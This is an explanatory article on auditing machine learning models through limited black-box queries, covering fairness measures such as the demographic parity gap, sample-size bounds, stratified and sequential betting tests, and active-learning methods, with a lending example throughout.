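# Auditing machine learning models with few black-box queries: fairness and other properties

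## What a black-box audit measures

In a black-box audit, the auditor sends inputs to a machine learning model and reads its outputs, but cannot see its weights, code or training data. Regulators, researchers and advocacy groups work this way because the provider (the company or body that owns and serves the model) seldom gives them more access. They usually want to know something about the model as a whole, such as how differently it treats two groups of people, and they have to infer it from a limited number of outputs. A query is one input together with the model's output for it. The audit set is the set of inputs the auditor has queried so far.

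Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or reject loan applications. An auditor can submit applications through the lender's interface and wants to know whether the model approves people in group A more often than people in group B.

The Student Borrower Protection Center, a US advocacy organisation, ran a similar test on real lenders in 2020. As it reported in *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* (2020), its staff entered details of fictional borrowers into the public rate-check page of Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning, and varied only the university. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over a five-year loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the organisation's claims, according to Fintech Nexus. The test isolated the effect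 of one form field on the price offered, not on the approval decision. It could not show how often Upstart approved real Black and white applicants, because the few fictional borrowers were not a sample of the people who apply.

### Who knows what

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) sets out assumptions about what an auditor knows, and much of the later theory builds on them. The auditor knows the input distribution (what sort of people apply, and how often) and which group each applicant belongs to. The auditor also knows the hypothesis class, meaning the set of models the provider might be using, such as all linear classifiers, but not which model in that class the provider uses. Given any candidate model, the auditor can compute how it treats the two groups without querying the provider, so queries serve only to find out which candidates could be the provider's model.

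*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) describes a provider that knows which property the auditor is measuring and which group each person belongs to.

Real audits don't always meet these assumptions. The lender has records of who applies, but an outside auditor may have to use census data instead. A loan form may not ask for race. Godinot and colleagues have the provider declare the hypothesis class before the audit, and a false declaration would undermine any conclusion that depends on it. Random sampling, the simplest auditing method, doesn't need a hypothesis class.

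### The demographic parity gap and two alternatives

Most of the theory concerns one property, the demographic parity gap. For a model h it is the rate of positive decisions in one group minus the rate in the other:

μ(h) = P(h(x) = yes, given that x is in group A) − P(h(x) = yes, given that x is in group B)

Suppose that ten people apply to the lender, numbered by income from the lowest to the highest.

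| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | B | B | A | B | B | A | A | B | A | A |
| Decision | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The lender approves three of the five applicants in group A and one of the five in group B, so μ(h) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A negative value would mean that group B had the higher approval rate.

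The model behind this table does not use group as an input. It approves everyone from the seventh income upwards, and the gap arises because group A earns more. Real models can behave this way too. NCLC, in *APPENDIX B Examples of Discrimination* (2025), noted that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at lower rates although it used neither race nor proxies for race. The gap also depends on who applies. If only applicants 7 to 10 had applied, the same model would have approved all of them and the gap would be zero.

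US employment guidelines instead compare selection rates by taking their ratio. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The ten applicants give a ratio of 0.2 / 0.6, or about 33%, which is below the threshold. Ratios and differences can disagree. Approval rates of 92% and 84% differ by 0.08 and pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of about 91%, while rates of 10% and 2% differ by the same amount but fail with a ratio of 20%. Yan and Zhang suggest thinking of a small demographic parity gap as a stronger version of the rule, but this holds only where approval is common, because a gap of size g passes the ratio test only if the higher rate is at least 5g.

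The rule may not last much longer in its present form. In October 2026, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House a final rule for review that would rescind the interpretive parts of its guidelines, with a planned effective date in January 2027 (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026). In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has already removed the "effects test", which could treat a neutral practice as discriminatory because of its results, from its federal credit rules (National Law Review, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). State law can also cover disparate impact. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025)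 that the lender Earnest would pay to resolve allegations that included a failure to test its models for disparate impact. An audit can measure a gap in a model's results, but whether that gap is a violation depends on the jurisdiction.

Critics of demographic parity often complain that it ignores whether the decisions were right. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds, which accounts for this by requiring the model's decision to be independent of the group once the true outcome is fixed. For the lender, this means that A and B have equal approval rates among members who would repay, and also among those who would not.

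If applicants 7 to 10 would repay and the others would not, the model satisfies equalized odds, while its demographic parity gap stays at 0.4. If applicant 5 would also repay, the model approves all the applicants who would repay in group A but only half of those in group B, so it violates equalized odds even though its demographic parity gap is still 0.4.

An auditor cannot observe whether applicant 5 would have repaid, because the lender turned that person down. Demographic parity needs only decisions and group membership, not true outcomes, and Godinot and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing it in their 2024 paper. But it is a limited measure, since a lender that refuses all ten applicants has a gap of zero.

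### Estimating, testing and looking for failures

An auditor who cannot query everyone has to settle for an approximate answer, and two numbers describe how approximate. The tolerance ε is the largest error the auditor will accept. The failure probability δ is the chance of exceeding it. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, uses the standard form of the requirement for a different fairness measure; for the demographic parity gap, with μ̂ as the auditor's estimate, it reads:

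P(|μ̂ − μ(h)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose an auditor reports a gap of 0.38, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The procedure that produced this estimate comes within 0.05 of the true gap at least 99 times in 100. When the lender's model is fixed, the randomness comes from the auditor's random choice of applicants. The query complexity of a task is the number of queries needed to achieve a given ε and δ.

Estimating the gap in this sense differs from testing whether it exceeds a threshold. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) formulate the audit as such a test in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. The auditor computes the gap on the audit set and flags the provider if the gap's absolute value is above the permitted level. Taken literally, the verdict concerns only the people in the audit set, and extending it to all applicants again requires ε and δ.

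The test gets harder as the lender's true gap approaches the permitted gap. Suppose the permitted gap is 0.1. If the true gap is 0.4, a tolerance of 0.1 is enough to show a violation, because the estimate will be at least 0.3 and the auditor can then conclude that the true gap is at least 0.2. If the true gap is 0.11, the auditor needs a tolerance below 0.005 to be sure of showing a violation. That tolerance is twenty times finer, and random sampling needs about 400 times as many queries to reach it, because the number of queries grows as 1/ε² for a tolerance of ε. If the true gap is exactly 0.1, no tolerance above zero is enough to establish whether the lender is within the limit.

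An auditor can also look for individual failures, such as an applicant whom the lender refuses although it approves someone identical in everything but group. One such pair proves that the failure exists, but proving that no such pair exists would require querying the whole input space, as Godinot and colleagues observed in 2024. If the lender's model fails on one application in a thousand, 100 random queries will miss the problem about 90% of the time, though they can still give a rough estimate of the average gap between groups.

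### What each answer rules out

An auditor who knows the hypothesis class can learn about applicants without querying the model on them. Suppose the lender has declared that its model is a cut-off on income but has not disclosed the cut-off. There are eleven possibilities for the ten applicants. The cut-off can sit at any applicant from 1 to 10, in which case the lender approves that person and everyone with a higher income, or above all of them (position 11), in which case the lender refuses everyone. These eleven threshold classifiers are the hypothesis class.

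Threshold classifiers are a very rigid class. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a hypothesis class can label in every possible way. Threshold classifiers have a VC dimension of 1 because the cut-off can be set to either approve or refuse applicant 4, but no cut-off approves applicant 4 while refusing applicant 8.

The version space is the set of models in the class that agree with every answer so far. Its μ-diameter is the largest difference in the audited property between any two of these models. In the audit below, the lender's true cut-off is at applicant 7.

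| Query | Answer | Cut-offs still possible | Gaps still possible | μ-diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 1 to 11 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Applicant 5 | no | 6 to 11 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Applicant 8 | yes | 6, 7, 8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Applicant 7 | yes | 6, 7 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Applicant 6 | no | 7 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first answer eliminates five of the eleven cut-offs but does not change the μ-diameter. Ruling out models does not always narrow the range of possible gaps, so an auditor who cares about the gap should choose queries for their effect on the diameter. Choosing each query based on earlier answers, as the auditor does here, is called active auditing.

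With a tolerance of 0.1, the auditor can stop after the third query. Two cut-offs still fit the answers, with gaps of 0.4 and 0.6, so an estimate of 0.5 is within 0.1 of both. That is accurate enough even though the auditor has not identified the lender's model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) reports the same pattern in experiments, where fairness estimates were accurate while several models still fitted the answers.

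The estimate of 0.5 meets two separate standards in the literature. Direct estimation requires only that the estimate be within ε of the model's gap at the time of the audit. Manipulation-proof estimation, which Yan and Zhang introduced, requires it to be within ε of the gap of every model in the version space, so that it remains accurate even if the provider later switches to another model that gives the same outputs on the audit set. If the version space has a μ-diameter of at most 2ε, the auditor can always meet this second standard by reporting the midpoint between the smallest and largest gaps.

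These results depend on the model class being rigid. If the lender could be using any rule at all, then all 1,024 ways of labelling the ten applicants are possible and the VC dimension is 10. The same three answers then leave 128 models, because an answer about one applicant carries no information about another. Among those models, the largest gap in favour of group A is 0.8 and the largest in favour of group B is 0.6, so the μ-diameter is 1.4.

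### Why queries are scarce

With ten applicants, the auditor could ask about all of them, but a real lender's form allows far more combinations of answers than anyone could submit. Each query costs money if the provider charges for calls, or takes staff time if someone has to fill in a web page. An interface may also limit calls per hour.

Providers have their own reasons for keeping the number of queries low. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that companies resist access, citing trade secrecy and privacy. They add that outsiders can infer characteristics of a model, extract its training data or train a copy of it, even if they can only submit inputs and see outputs. A competitor could learn as much from the answers as an auditor could. Godinot and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, therefore expect the auditor and the provider to agree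 on a limited query budget before the audit begins.

Data-protection laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, also restrict how an auditor may use real people's records as inputs, including the income and debts that a realistic application contains. They are stricter about ethnicity, which the auditor may need to sort applicants into groups. Invented applicants avoid these restrictions, but they may not resemble the people who apply.

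The number of queries seems to matter more for estimating gaps between groups than access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps, then trained neural networks to estimate each gap using between 4 and 100 queries. In some runs, the networks could also see the classifier's internal layers. Extra queries and larger estimating networks improved the estimates more than this internal access did. The classifiers had only five inputs and were trained on synthetic data, so the result may not apply to a large commercial model. Internal access was decisive, however, for detecting manipulated answers.

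### How a provider can defeat the audit

The provider can change the model after the audit. Once the auditor has stopped at three queries, the lender can move its cut-off from applicant 7 to applicant 6, which raises the gap from 0.4 to 0.6 but still matches all three answers. The provider can also alter answers during the audit, returning "yes" for a few members of group B whom the model refuses. Or it can run one model behind the interface that the auditor queries and another behind the page where customers apply.

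## Random sampling and the cost of estimating a group gap

The simplest way to estimate a demographic parity gap is to draw people at random from each group, query the model on them, and subtract one group's approval rate from the other's. Yan and Zhang use this method as a baseline for their own algorithms, as do many later papers. The number of queries it needs can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

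### How many people per group

Suppose the auditor draws m people at random from group A and m from group B, and queries the lender's model on all of them. The share approved in each sample estimates that group's approval rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how often such an estimate is wrong by t or more:

P(|estimated rate − true rate| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2mt²)

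If both rates are within ε/2 of the truth, their difference is within ε, so the auditor sets t = ε/2. Either estimate could fail, and the chance that at least one does is no more than the sum of the two separate chances (the union bound). Each estimate may therefore use up half of the failure probability δ:

2·exp(−mε²/2) ≤ δ/2, which gives m ≥ (2/ε²)·ln(4/δ)

For δ = 0.05, a tolerance of 0.05 requires 3,506 people per group, or 7,012 queries in all. A tolerance of 0.01 requires 87,641 per group, or more than 175,000 queries.

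Most statisticians would give a much smaller number for the first case, about 769 per group, because they treat the estimated gap as normally distributed. A yes/no answer has a variance of at most 1/4, so the difference between two averages of m answers has a variance of at most 1/(2m). A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Setting 1.96·√(1/(2m)) equal to 0.05 gives m ≈ 769.

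More than half of the discrepancy comes from splitting the tolerance. Allowing each rate an error of only ε/2 guards against both estimates being wrong by the full amount in opposite directions, which seldom happens. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the difference itself gives m ≥ ln(2/δ)/ε², or 1,476 per group. The remaining factor of about two comes from requiring a guarantee that holds at every sample size and for every pair of approval rates. The normal approximation can fail when samples are small or rates are extreme. If the lender refuses all 30 people sampled from group B, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for that group's rate, even though a lender that approves 5% of the group would refuse all 30 about a fifth of the time.

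Both calculations assume the worst case, an approval rate near 50%, where answers vary most. If the lender approves 10% of group A and 5% of group B, the normal approximation gives only 212 people per group, but the auditor does not know these rates beforehand.

The number of queries in these formulas doesn't depend on the size of the model or the population. An auditor needs as many queries for a linear classifier with ten parameters as for a neural network with billions, and as many for ten thousand applicants as for ten million. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* contrasts this with auditing by first reconstructing the model, for which it gives a typical query count of around d/ε², where d is the VC dimension or a similar measure. Random sampling does require that the draws come from the population being audited and that the model stay fixed during sampling.

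### When one group is rare

The auditor can't always choose how many people to query from each group, as we have assumed so far. An auditor who watches decisions on real applications as they arrive, or who learns each person's group only afterwards, has to take the groups in whatever proportion they come. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a worked example based on US census data, in which 2,562 of the 38,869 people, or about 7%, were Black.

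Most of the error then comes from the smaller group. If that group makes up a share p of the sample, the worst-case variance of the estimated gap is 1/(4p(1 − p)) times the variance with an equal split. For the proportion in the census example, this factor is about 4, so the 1,538 queries given by the normal approximation increase to roughly 6,200. Most of the extra queries go to the larger group, whose approval rate the auditor already knows well.

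Stratified sampling avoids this waste. The auditor divides the population into groups (strata) and fixes the number of queries in each. This number can be the same for every stratum, as in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024), or roughly proportional to stratum size, as in the language-model experiments in *Audit Me If You Can*.

The best allocation depends on the quantity the auditor wants to estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on human checking of AI outputs, shows that for an average over the whole population, minimising a Hoeffding-type bound gives allocation in proportion to stratum size. Minimising the variance gives Neyman allocation, which is proportional to stratum size times the standard deviation of the answers. In a demographic parity gap, however, both groups count equally regardless of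 size. Applying the same derivation to the gap gives an equal split under the Hoeffding criterion and a split in proportion to the standard deviations alone under the variance criterion.

For yes/no answers, the equal and optimal splits are usually close, because the standard deviation, √(r(1 − r)) for an approval rate r, hardly changes in the middle of the range. Singh and colleagues' model predicted a high income for 35% of Black people and 44% of white people, which gives standard deviations of 0.476 and 0.496 and an optimal split of 49 to 51. With approval rates of 50% and 2%, the optimal split is 78 to 22 and takes about a quarter fewer queries than an equal split. An equal split never takes more than twice the optimal number.

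De Vos and colleagues found the same in experiments on three datasets of census records, German credit applications and criminal-justice records. They treated the recorded outcomes as the answers of a black-box model and repeated each audit 300 times. Equal and Neyman allocation both beat uniform sampling when the audit covered a single attribute, but their average errors differed by less than 0.001. Neyman allocation was also idealised, since it requires the auditor to know the standard deviations in advance, and for yes/no answers that is practically the same as knowing the approval rates.

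An auditor could learn the standard deviations while sampling. *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2025) introduced a rule called Variance-UCB, which picks the next group using a deliberately high estimate of each group's variance. The researchers proved that, when the target is the sum of the groups' variances (as it is for a gap), the excess over the best allocation shrinks roughly as log T/T for a budget of T queries. The constants are too large for this guarantee to be useful in a small audit. With two groups and 1,538 queries, the leading term of the bound for yes/no answers still allows an excess of at least 80%, little better than the 100% limit for an equal split. For a gap between two groups, an equal split seems good enough unless one of the approval rates is known to be extreme.

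### Detecting a gap instead of measuring it

For auditors who only need to test whether a gap exceeds a permitted level, Singh and colleagues give a closed formula for the number of queries. The null hypothesis is that the gap is at most the permitted level g₀. The auditor chooses a significance level α, which is the chance of wrongly flagging a compliant model, and a power, which is the chance of flagging a model whose true gap is τ. With the optimal split between groups, the total number of queries is

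n = ((z_α + z_power)·(σ_A + σ_B)/(τ − g₀))²

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the answers in each group, and the z values come from the normal distribution (1.96 for α = 0.05 and 0.84 for a power of 80%).

In the census example, the gap was 0.093. Detecting it with 80% power against a permitted gap of zero takes about 855 queries, far fewer than the 7,012 from the Hoeffding calculation. The result is also weaker, because the estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.065 and the audit misses one in five violations of this size. If the regulator permitted a gap of 0.05, detecting the violation in the same model would take about 4,000 queries.

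Measures based on errors require more queries. Singh and colleagues also calculated how many queries it takes to detect a gap in true positive rates, here the share of high earners whom the model correctly identifies. This gap was larger, at 0.11, but the audit required 1,379 queries because only high earners count toward this rate. The auditor also needs to know who the high earners are. For negative predictive value (the share of "low income" predictions that are correct), the gap was only 0.003, and the formula gave 846,671 queries.

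The formula's weakness is that it requires a value for τ, the gap the audit is supposed to find. Singh and colleagues suggest estimating τ from earlier audits or a small pilot study. An auditor who assumes a gap of 0.1 when the true gap is 0.05 will make only a quarter of the queries needed, and may then mistake a failure to detect the gap for evidence of fairness.

Later papers show how often this problem arises in small subgroups. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models, simulated testing for a gap of 0.05 in an error-based measure. The test found the gap 9% of the time with 500 patients per group, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark had 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap of 0.15 in subgroups of different sizes,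 and its test certified the gap in about 9% of runs with 5 people and about 95% with 120. The paper recommends reporting an uncertified subgroup as unresolved, together with the smallest gap the test could have detected.

The normal approximation behind Singh and colleagues' formula is doubtful at these sizes. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses it only for subgroups of at least 30 people and uses a Bayesian test for smaller ones. It also shows which subgroup sizes are too small for any result to count as a violation. If a model refuses 40% of people overall, at least 8 people in a group of 10 must be refused before the test can find a violation. An auditor of demographic parity can often get past such limits by querying more people from the subgroup, but a hospital that needs recorded outcomes is limited to the patients it has.

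### Stopping early by betting

All of these methods fix the number of queries in advance, so an auditor who planned for a small gap still makes thousands of queries even if the first hundred reveal a large one. Checking the results along the way and stopping once they are significant is invalid, because each extra check is another chance for a fair model to fail by luck.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solved this problem with a method in which the auditor places imaginary bets that the model is unfair. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the auditor picks a stake λ between −1/2 and 1/2, then queries the model on one random person from each group. Writing Y_A and Y_B for the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the wealth changes as follows:

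new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ·(Y_A − Y_B))

A positive stake is a bet that the model approves group A more often. At λ = 1/2, wealth grows by half when the model approves the person from A and refuses the one from B. Wealth falls by half when the decisions are reversed, and stays the same when both people get the same decision.

If the two groups have equal approval rates, Y_A − Y_B averages zero, so no choice of stakes makes a profit on average. Suppose the auditor stops if wealth reaches 20, which happens with probability q. The average final wealth is then at least 20q, but in a fair game it cannot exceed the starting wealth of 1, so q is at most 1/20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which states that the probability that wealth in such a game ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The bound covers all rounds, so the auditor can check after each one and stop at any time. Flagging the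 model when wealth reaches 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the audit lasts.

The stake has to depend only on earlier answers. Chugg and colleagues set it with an existing algorithm, Online Newton Step, which starts the stake at zero and moves it towards whichever group has been doing better. If there is a gap, wealth then grows exponentially. For example, if a lender approves 60% of group A and 20% of group B, a stake of 1/2 makes wealth grow by about 15% per round, and wealth typically reaches 20 after some 22 rounds, or 44 queries. If the rates are 52.5% and 47.5%, even the best fixed stake takes around 1,200 rounds. The auditor does not have to know the size of the gap beforehand.

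Chugg and colleagues proved that the expected number of rounds is at most on the order of (1/Δ²)·log(1/(Δ²α)) for a gap of size Δ. This matches a known worst-case lower bound, log(1/α)/Δ², except for a logarithmic factor. The constants in the proof are loose, so the upper bound for a gap of 0.4 is more than 5,000 rounds.

If a rule permits a small gap ε, the auditor splits the starting wealth between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtracts ε from the difference in every bet. The number of queries needed then depends on 1/(Δ − ε)². If one group arrives less often, the auditor waits for its next member and bets using the average of the answers collected from the other group in the meantime. The auditor can therefore bet only as often as members of the rarer group arrive.

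Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests, which check how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if group labels were shuffled. They used models with gaps of 0.034 on credit-default data, 0.09 on census data and about 0.06 on insurance data. Repeating a permutation test after every batch without correction sometimes detected the gap sooner than betting, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. Correcting for the repeated testing controlled the false-alarm rate but made the test slower than betting. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, betting's false-alarm rate stayed within the permitted limit, while that of the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded it. They did not compare betting with other sequential tests.

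A betting audit can flag a model but cannot clear it, because low wealth may only mean that the gap is small or the audit was short. One remedy is to play a separate game against every possible value of the gap and keep the values not ruled out. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) does this for scores computed from partly mislabelled data, and obtains an interval that remains valid whenever the auditor stops. An auditor could stop once such an interval is narrow enough or lies entirely on one side of the legal limit.

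Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, used another method that can conclude either that a model's gap is above a limit or that it is below it. After each query, the method finds the best-fitting explanation with a gap above the limit and the best-fitting one with a gap below it, and stops when one fits the answers sufficiently better than the other. They set the limit at 0.05 and the budget at 4,000 queries, and ran each audit 20 times on models trained on two income datasets, Adult and ACS. The table gives the results for one model on each dataset. Equal opportunity here compares approval rates only among people whose true outcome is positive.

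| Measure and dataset | True gap | Distance from limit | Mean queries | Correct verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, Adult | 0.172 | 0.122 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| Demographic parity, ACS | 0.092 | 0.042 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| Equal opportunity, ACS | 0.020 | 0.030 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Equal opportunity, Adult | 0.075 | 0.025 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

The savings are large only when the gap is far from the limit. A fixed sample of the full budget (3,362 queries in the last row, where the data ran out) gave the correct verdict in at least 95% of runs in all four cases. Pitsiorlas and colleagues took their stopping thresholds from a simpler kind of test and do not claim exact error rates. On another ACS model, whose equal-opportunity gap was only 0.0085, their method wrongly reported a violation in 2 of 20 runs. Chugg and colleagues' test takes longer to explain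 but has a proven bound on false alarms, which matters more if the verdict could lead to a penalty.

An audit can take fewer queries if the auditor also sees the raw numerical output from which the model derives its decision. With this access, the ACS demographic parity audit took 708 queries on average instead of 2,349. However, the version with access tests for a gap in the raw outputs, and a model can have such a gap without a matching one in its decisions. For equal opportunity, access to the raw outputs brought no consistent improvement.

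### More than two groups

With k groups, the auditor usually wants the largest gap between any two of them. If every group's approval rate is within ε/2 of the truth, every pairwise gap is within ε. Repeating the earlier calculation with k estimates instead of two gives

m ≥ (2/ε²)·ln(2k/δ) people per group

With ε and δ both at 0.05, auditing ten groups takes 4,794 queries per group, compared with 3,506 per group for two. These samples are enough to estimate all 45 pairwise gaps at once. The total rises to 47,940 queries because each group needs its own sample.

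The same query can help audit several attributes, since one applicant has both a sex and an age. De Vos and colleagues had two auditors, each studying one attribute, pool their answers, which cut the average error by 17% to 25%. Planning the queries jointly did not always help further. Five yes/no attributes give 32 combinations, and splitting the budget equally among them leaves too few queries for the combinations that contain most people. On the census data, the error under this plan stopped falling and began to rise as the number of attributes reached five.

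Chugg and colleagues extend betting to k groups by putting the groups in an order, playing one game for each neighbouring pair, and flagging the model if any game's wealth reaches (k − 1)/α. The order can greatly affect how long the audit takes. Suppose five groups have approval rates of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and the auditor lists them in that order. Each neighbouring pair differs by only 10 percentage points, while the first and last groups differ by 40, so the audit takes roughly sixteen times as long as comparing the first and last groups directly.

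Raising the threshold to allow for several games is known as a Bonferroni correction, and it relies only on the most successful game. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, studied ways of combining the wealth from all the games. They tested whether a model's average error was zero in every group, not whether the groups differed. In a simulation with 250 groups, multiplying the wealths was the fastest method when 75% of the groups had a problem, and it raised the alarm within about 50 rounds. When 1% had a problem, it had not raised the alarm after 1,000 rounds, because the games for the groups without a problem reduced the product. The Bonferroni test did well in that case. Half the average wealth plus half the product came close to the better method in both cases.

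Each of those rounds takes one answer from every group, so 50 rounds with 250 groups take 12,500 answers. Multiplying wealths is valid only when the games are independent. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C are not independent because they share the answers from B, so an auditor of pairwise gaps should average the wealths or use the Bonferroni threshold.

### Why the cost stays at 1/ε²

Stratification, better allocation and early stopping all reduce the number of queries an audit needs. But when the gap is near a legal limit, that number still grows as one over the square of the allowed error, and no method can avoid this without assumptions about the model.

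Suppose the auditor knows group B's approval rate exactly and has to decide whether group A's is 50% or 55%. Among 100 people from group A, the expected number of approvals is 50 or 55, but chance typically moves the count by about 5, so the two cases are hard to distinguish. Among 1,600 people, the expected number is 800 or 880, and chance typically moves the count by about 20. The difference between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of queries n, while the noise grows only as √n. If the two possible rates differ by ε, the difference in expected counts exceeds the noise once n is around 1/ε².

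Choosing people more cleverly does not help. Suppose the lender settled every applicant's decision in advance by tossing a coin that came up "yes" either 50% or 55% of the time. Each new answer is then one more toss of the same coin, no matter whom the auditor picks or how carefully the choice takes account of earlier answers. The auditor can avoid this limit only by querying a large part of the population. Yan and Zhang prove a lower bound for auditors who choose their queries adaptively.

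Real lenders' models, unlike coin tosses, usually treat similar applicants alike. With the income cut-off, the auditor could infer the decisions on applicants 1 to 4 from the refusal of applicant 5. Random sampling doesn't use such connections. To use them, an auditor has to assume something about the kind of model the lender runs.

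## Choosing queries when the model family is known

An auditor who knows what kind of model the lender runs can train a copy of it from the answers and measure the gap on the copy. Measuring the copy takes no queries, so the auditor needs them only to make the copy accurate enough. Yan and Zhang treat this as a second baseline alongside random sampling, then ask whether an auditor who wants only the gap can use fewer queries than learning the model takes. The estimates in this section have to be right only for the model as it stands during the audit. An auditor who learns the model accurately also gets a manipulation-proof estimate, which holds even if the lender later switches to another model that fits the answers, and random sampling does not guarantee this.

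### From an accurate copy to an accurate gap

Suppose the copy g and the lender's model h disagree on a share α of all applicants, and the smaller of the two groups makes up a share p of the population. Then the gap measured on the copy is off by at most α/p:

|μ(g) − μ(h)| ≤ α/p

The proof takes one group at a time. In group A, the two models' approval rates differ by at most the share of A's members on whom the models disagree. That share is the proportion of all applicants who are in A and get different decisions, divided by A's share of the population, which is at least p. The same holds for group B. Every applicant who gets different decisions belongs to A or B, so the two numerators sum to at most α, and the two differences in approval rates sum to at most α/p.

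With the ten applicants from the earlier example, p is 0.5. A copy with its cut-off at applicant 6 instead of 7 disagrees with the lender on one person in ten, so its gap can be off by at most 0.2. The error is exactly 0.2, because the copy's gap is 0.6 and the lender's is 0.4. A copy with its cut-off at applicant 5 disagrees with the lender on two people, one from each group. These errors cancel, so this less accurate copy gives the correct gap of 0.4.

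For a tolerance of ε, the copy may disagree with the lender on at most a share pε of people, where p is the smaller group's share of the population. With equal groups and a tolerance of 0.01, that is one person in 200. If one group makes up 7% of the population, as in the census example, it is about one in 1,400. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* points out that ordinary learning ignores group membership, so a copy may be less accurate for one group than for the other. Multiplying ε by p covers the worst case, where all the mistakes fall on the smaller group.

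### Querying only the disputed applicants

Even an auditor who queries people at random gains from knowing the hypothesis class. A candidate model that disagrees with the lender's on a share α of people matches m random answers with probability (1 − α)^m, so a few multiples of 1/α answers will usually rule it out. Ruling out every bad linear classifier at once takes more. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, cite a classic bound of order (d/α)·log(1/α) + (1/α)·log(1/δ) for d features. For a fixed d and p, the number of queries therefore grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for random sampling without a model. (The figure of d/ε² given earlier for reconstructing a model is the usual rate when the class may not contain the lender's model exactly.)

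Choosing the queries can reduce 1/ε to log(1/ε). The standard method is CAL, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who published it in 1994. The auditor goes through randomly drawn applicants and queries the lender only about those on whom models in the version space disagree. If the models all agree, the auditor already knows the answer. In the income example, once the lender has refused applicant 5 and approved applicant 8, the remaining cut-offs disagree only about applicants 6 and 7.

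Suppose every model left in the version space disagrees with the lender's on at most a share r of people. Halving r takes roughly d/r labelled applicants, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the auditor has to query only the disputed ones. If these make up a share θr of the population, each halving takes about θd queries. Reducing r from 1 to α takes log₂(1/α) halvings, so the auditor needs around θ·d·log(1/α) queries in total.

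The number θ is the disagreement coefficient. It is defined using the models that disagree with the lender's on at most a share r of people. The share of people on whom at least two of these models disagree is divided by r, and θ is the largest value of this ratio over all r above the target accuracy. For an income cut-off, the models within r of the true one have cut-offs up to r of the population away on either side, so they disagree on at most 2r of the population and θ is 2. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) shows more generally that the number of queries is logarithmic as long as θ stays bounded and some model in the class matches the answers exactly.

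A small group also increases the number of queries less under this method than under random querying. When p falls from 50% to 7%, the copy has to be seven times as accurate, so learning it from random queries takes about seven times as many queries. Disagreement-based querying needs about three more halvings.

Linear classifiers with many features are harder. If the boundary passes through the origin and people are spread uniformly over a sphere, θ for d features is within a factor of 4 of π√d when r is small, according to *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014). π√d is about 10 for ten features and 31 for a hundred. θ grows with d because the boundary can tilt in more directions, and a person counts as disputed if any one of these tilts changes the decision. In this setting, CAL needs on the order of d^1.5·log(1/ε) queries.

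Balcan and Long avoid the extra √d by ignoring rare disagreements. They prove that when two linear classifiers differ by a small angle, nearly all of their disagreement lies in a narrow band around the boundary of either one. Their learner therefore queries only people close to the boundary of its current best guess, and narrows the band in each round. This takes about d·log(1/ε) queries. The result holds for log-concave distributions, which include Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex shapes, but it requires a boundary through the origin. If the population is Gaussian and centred at the origin, a lender with such a boundary approves exactly half of all applicants.

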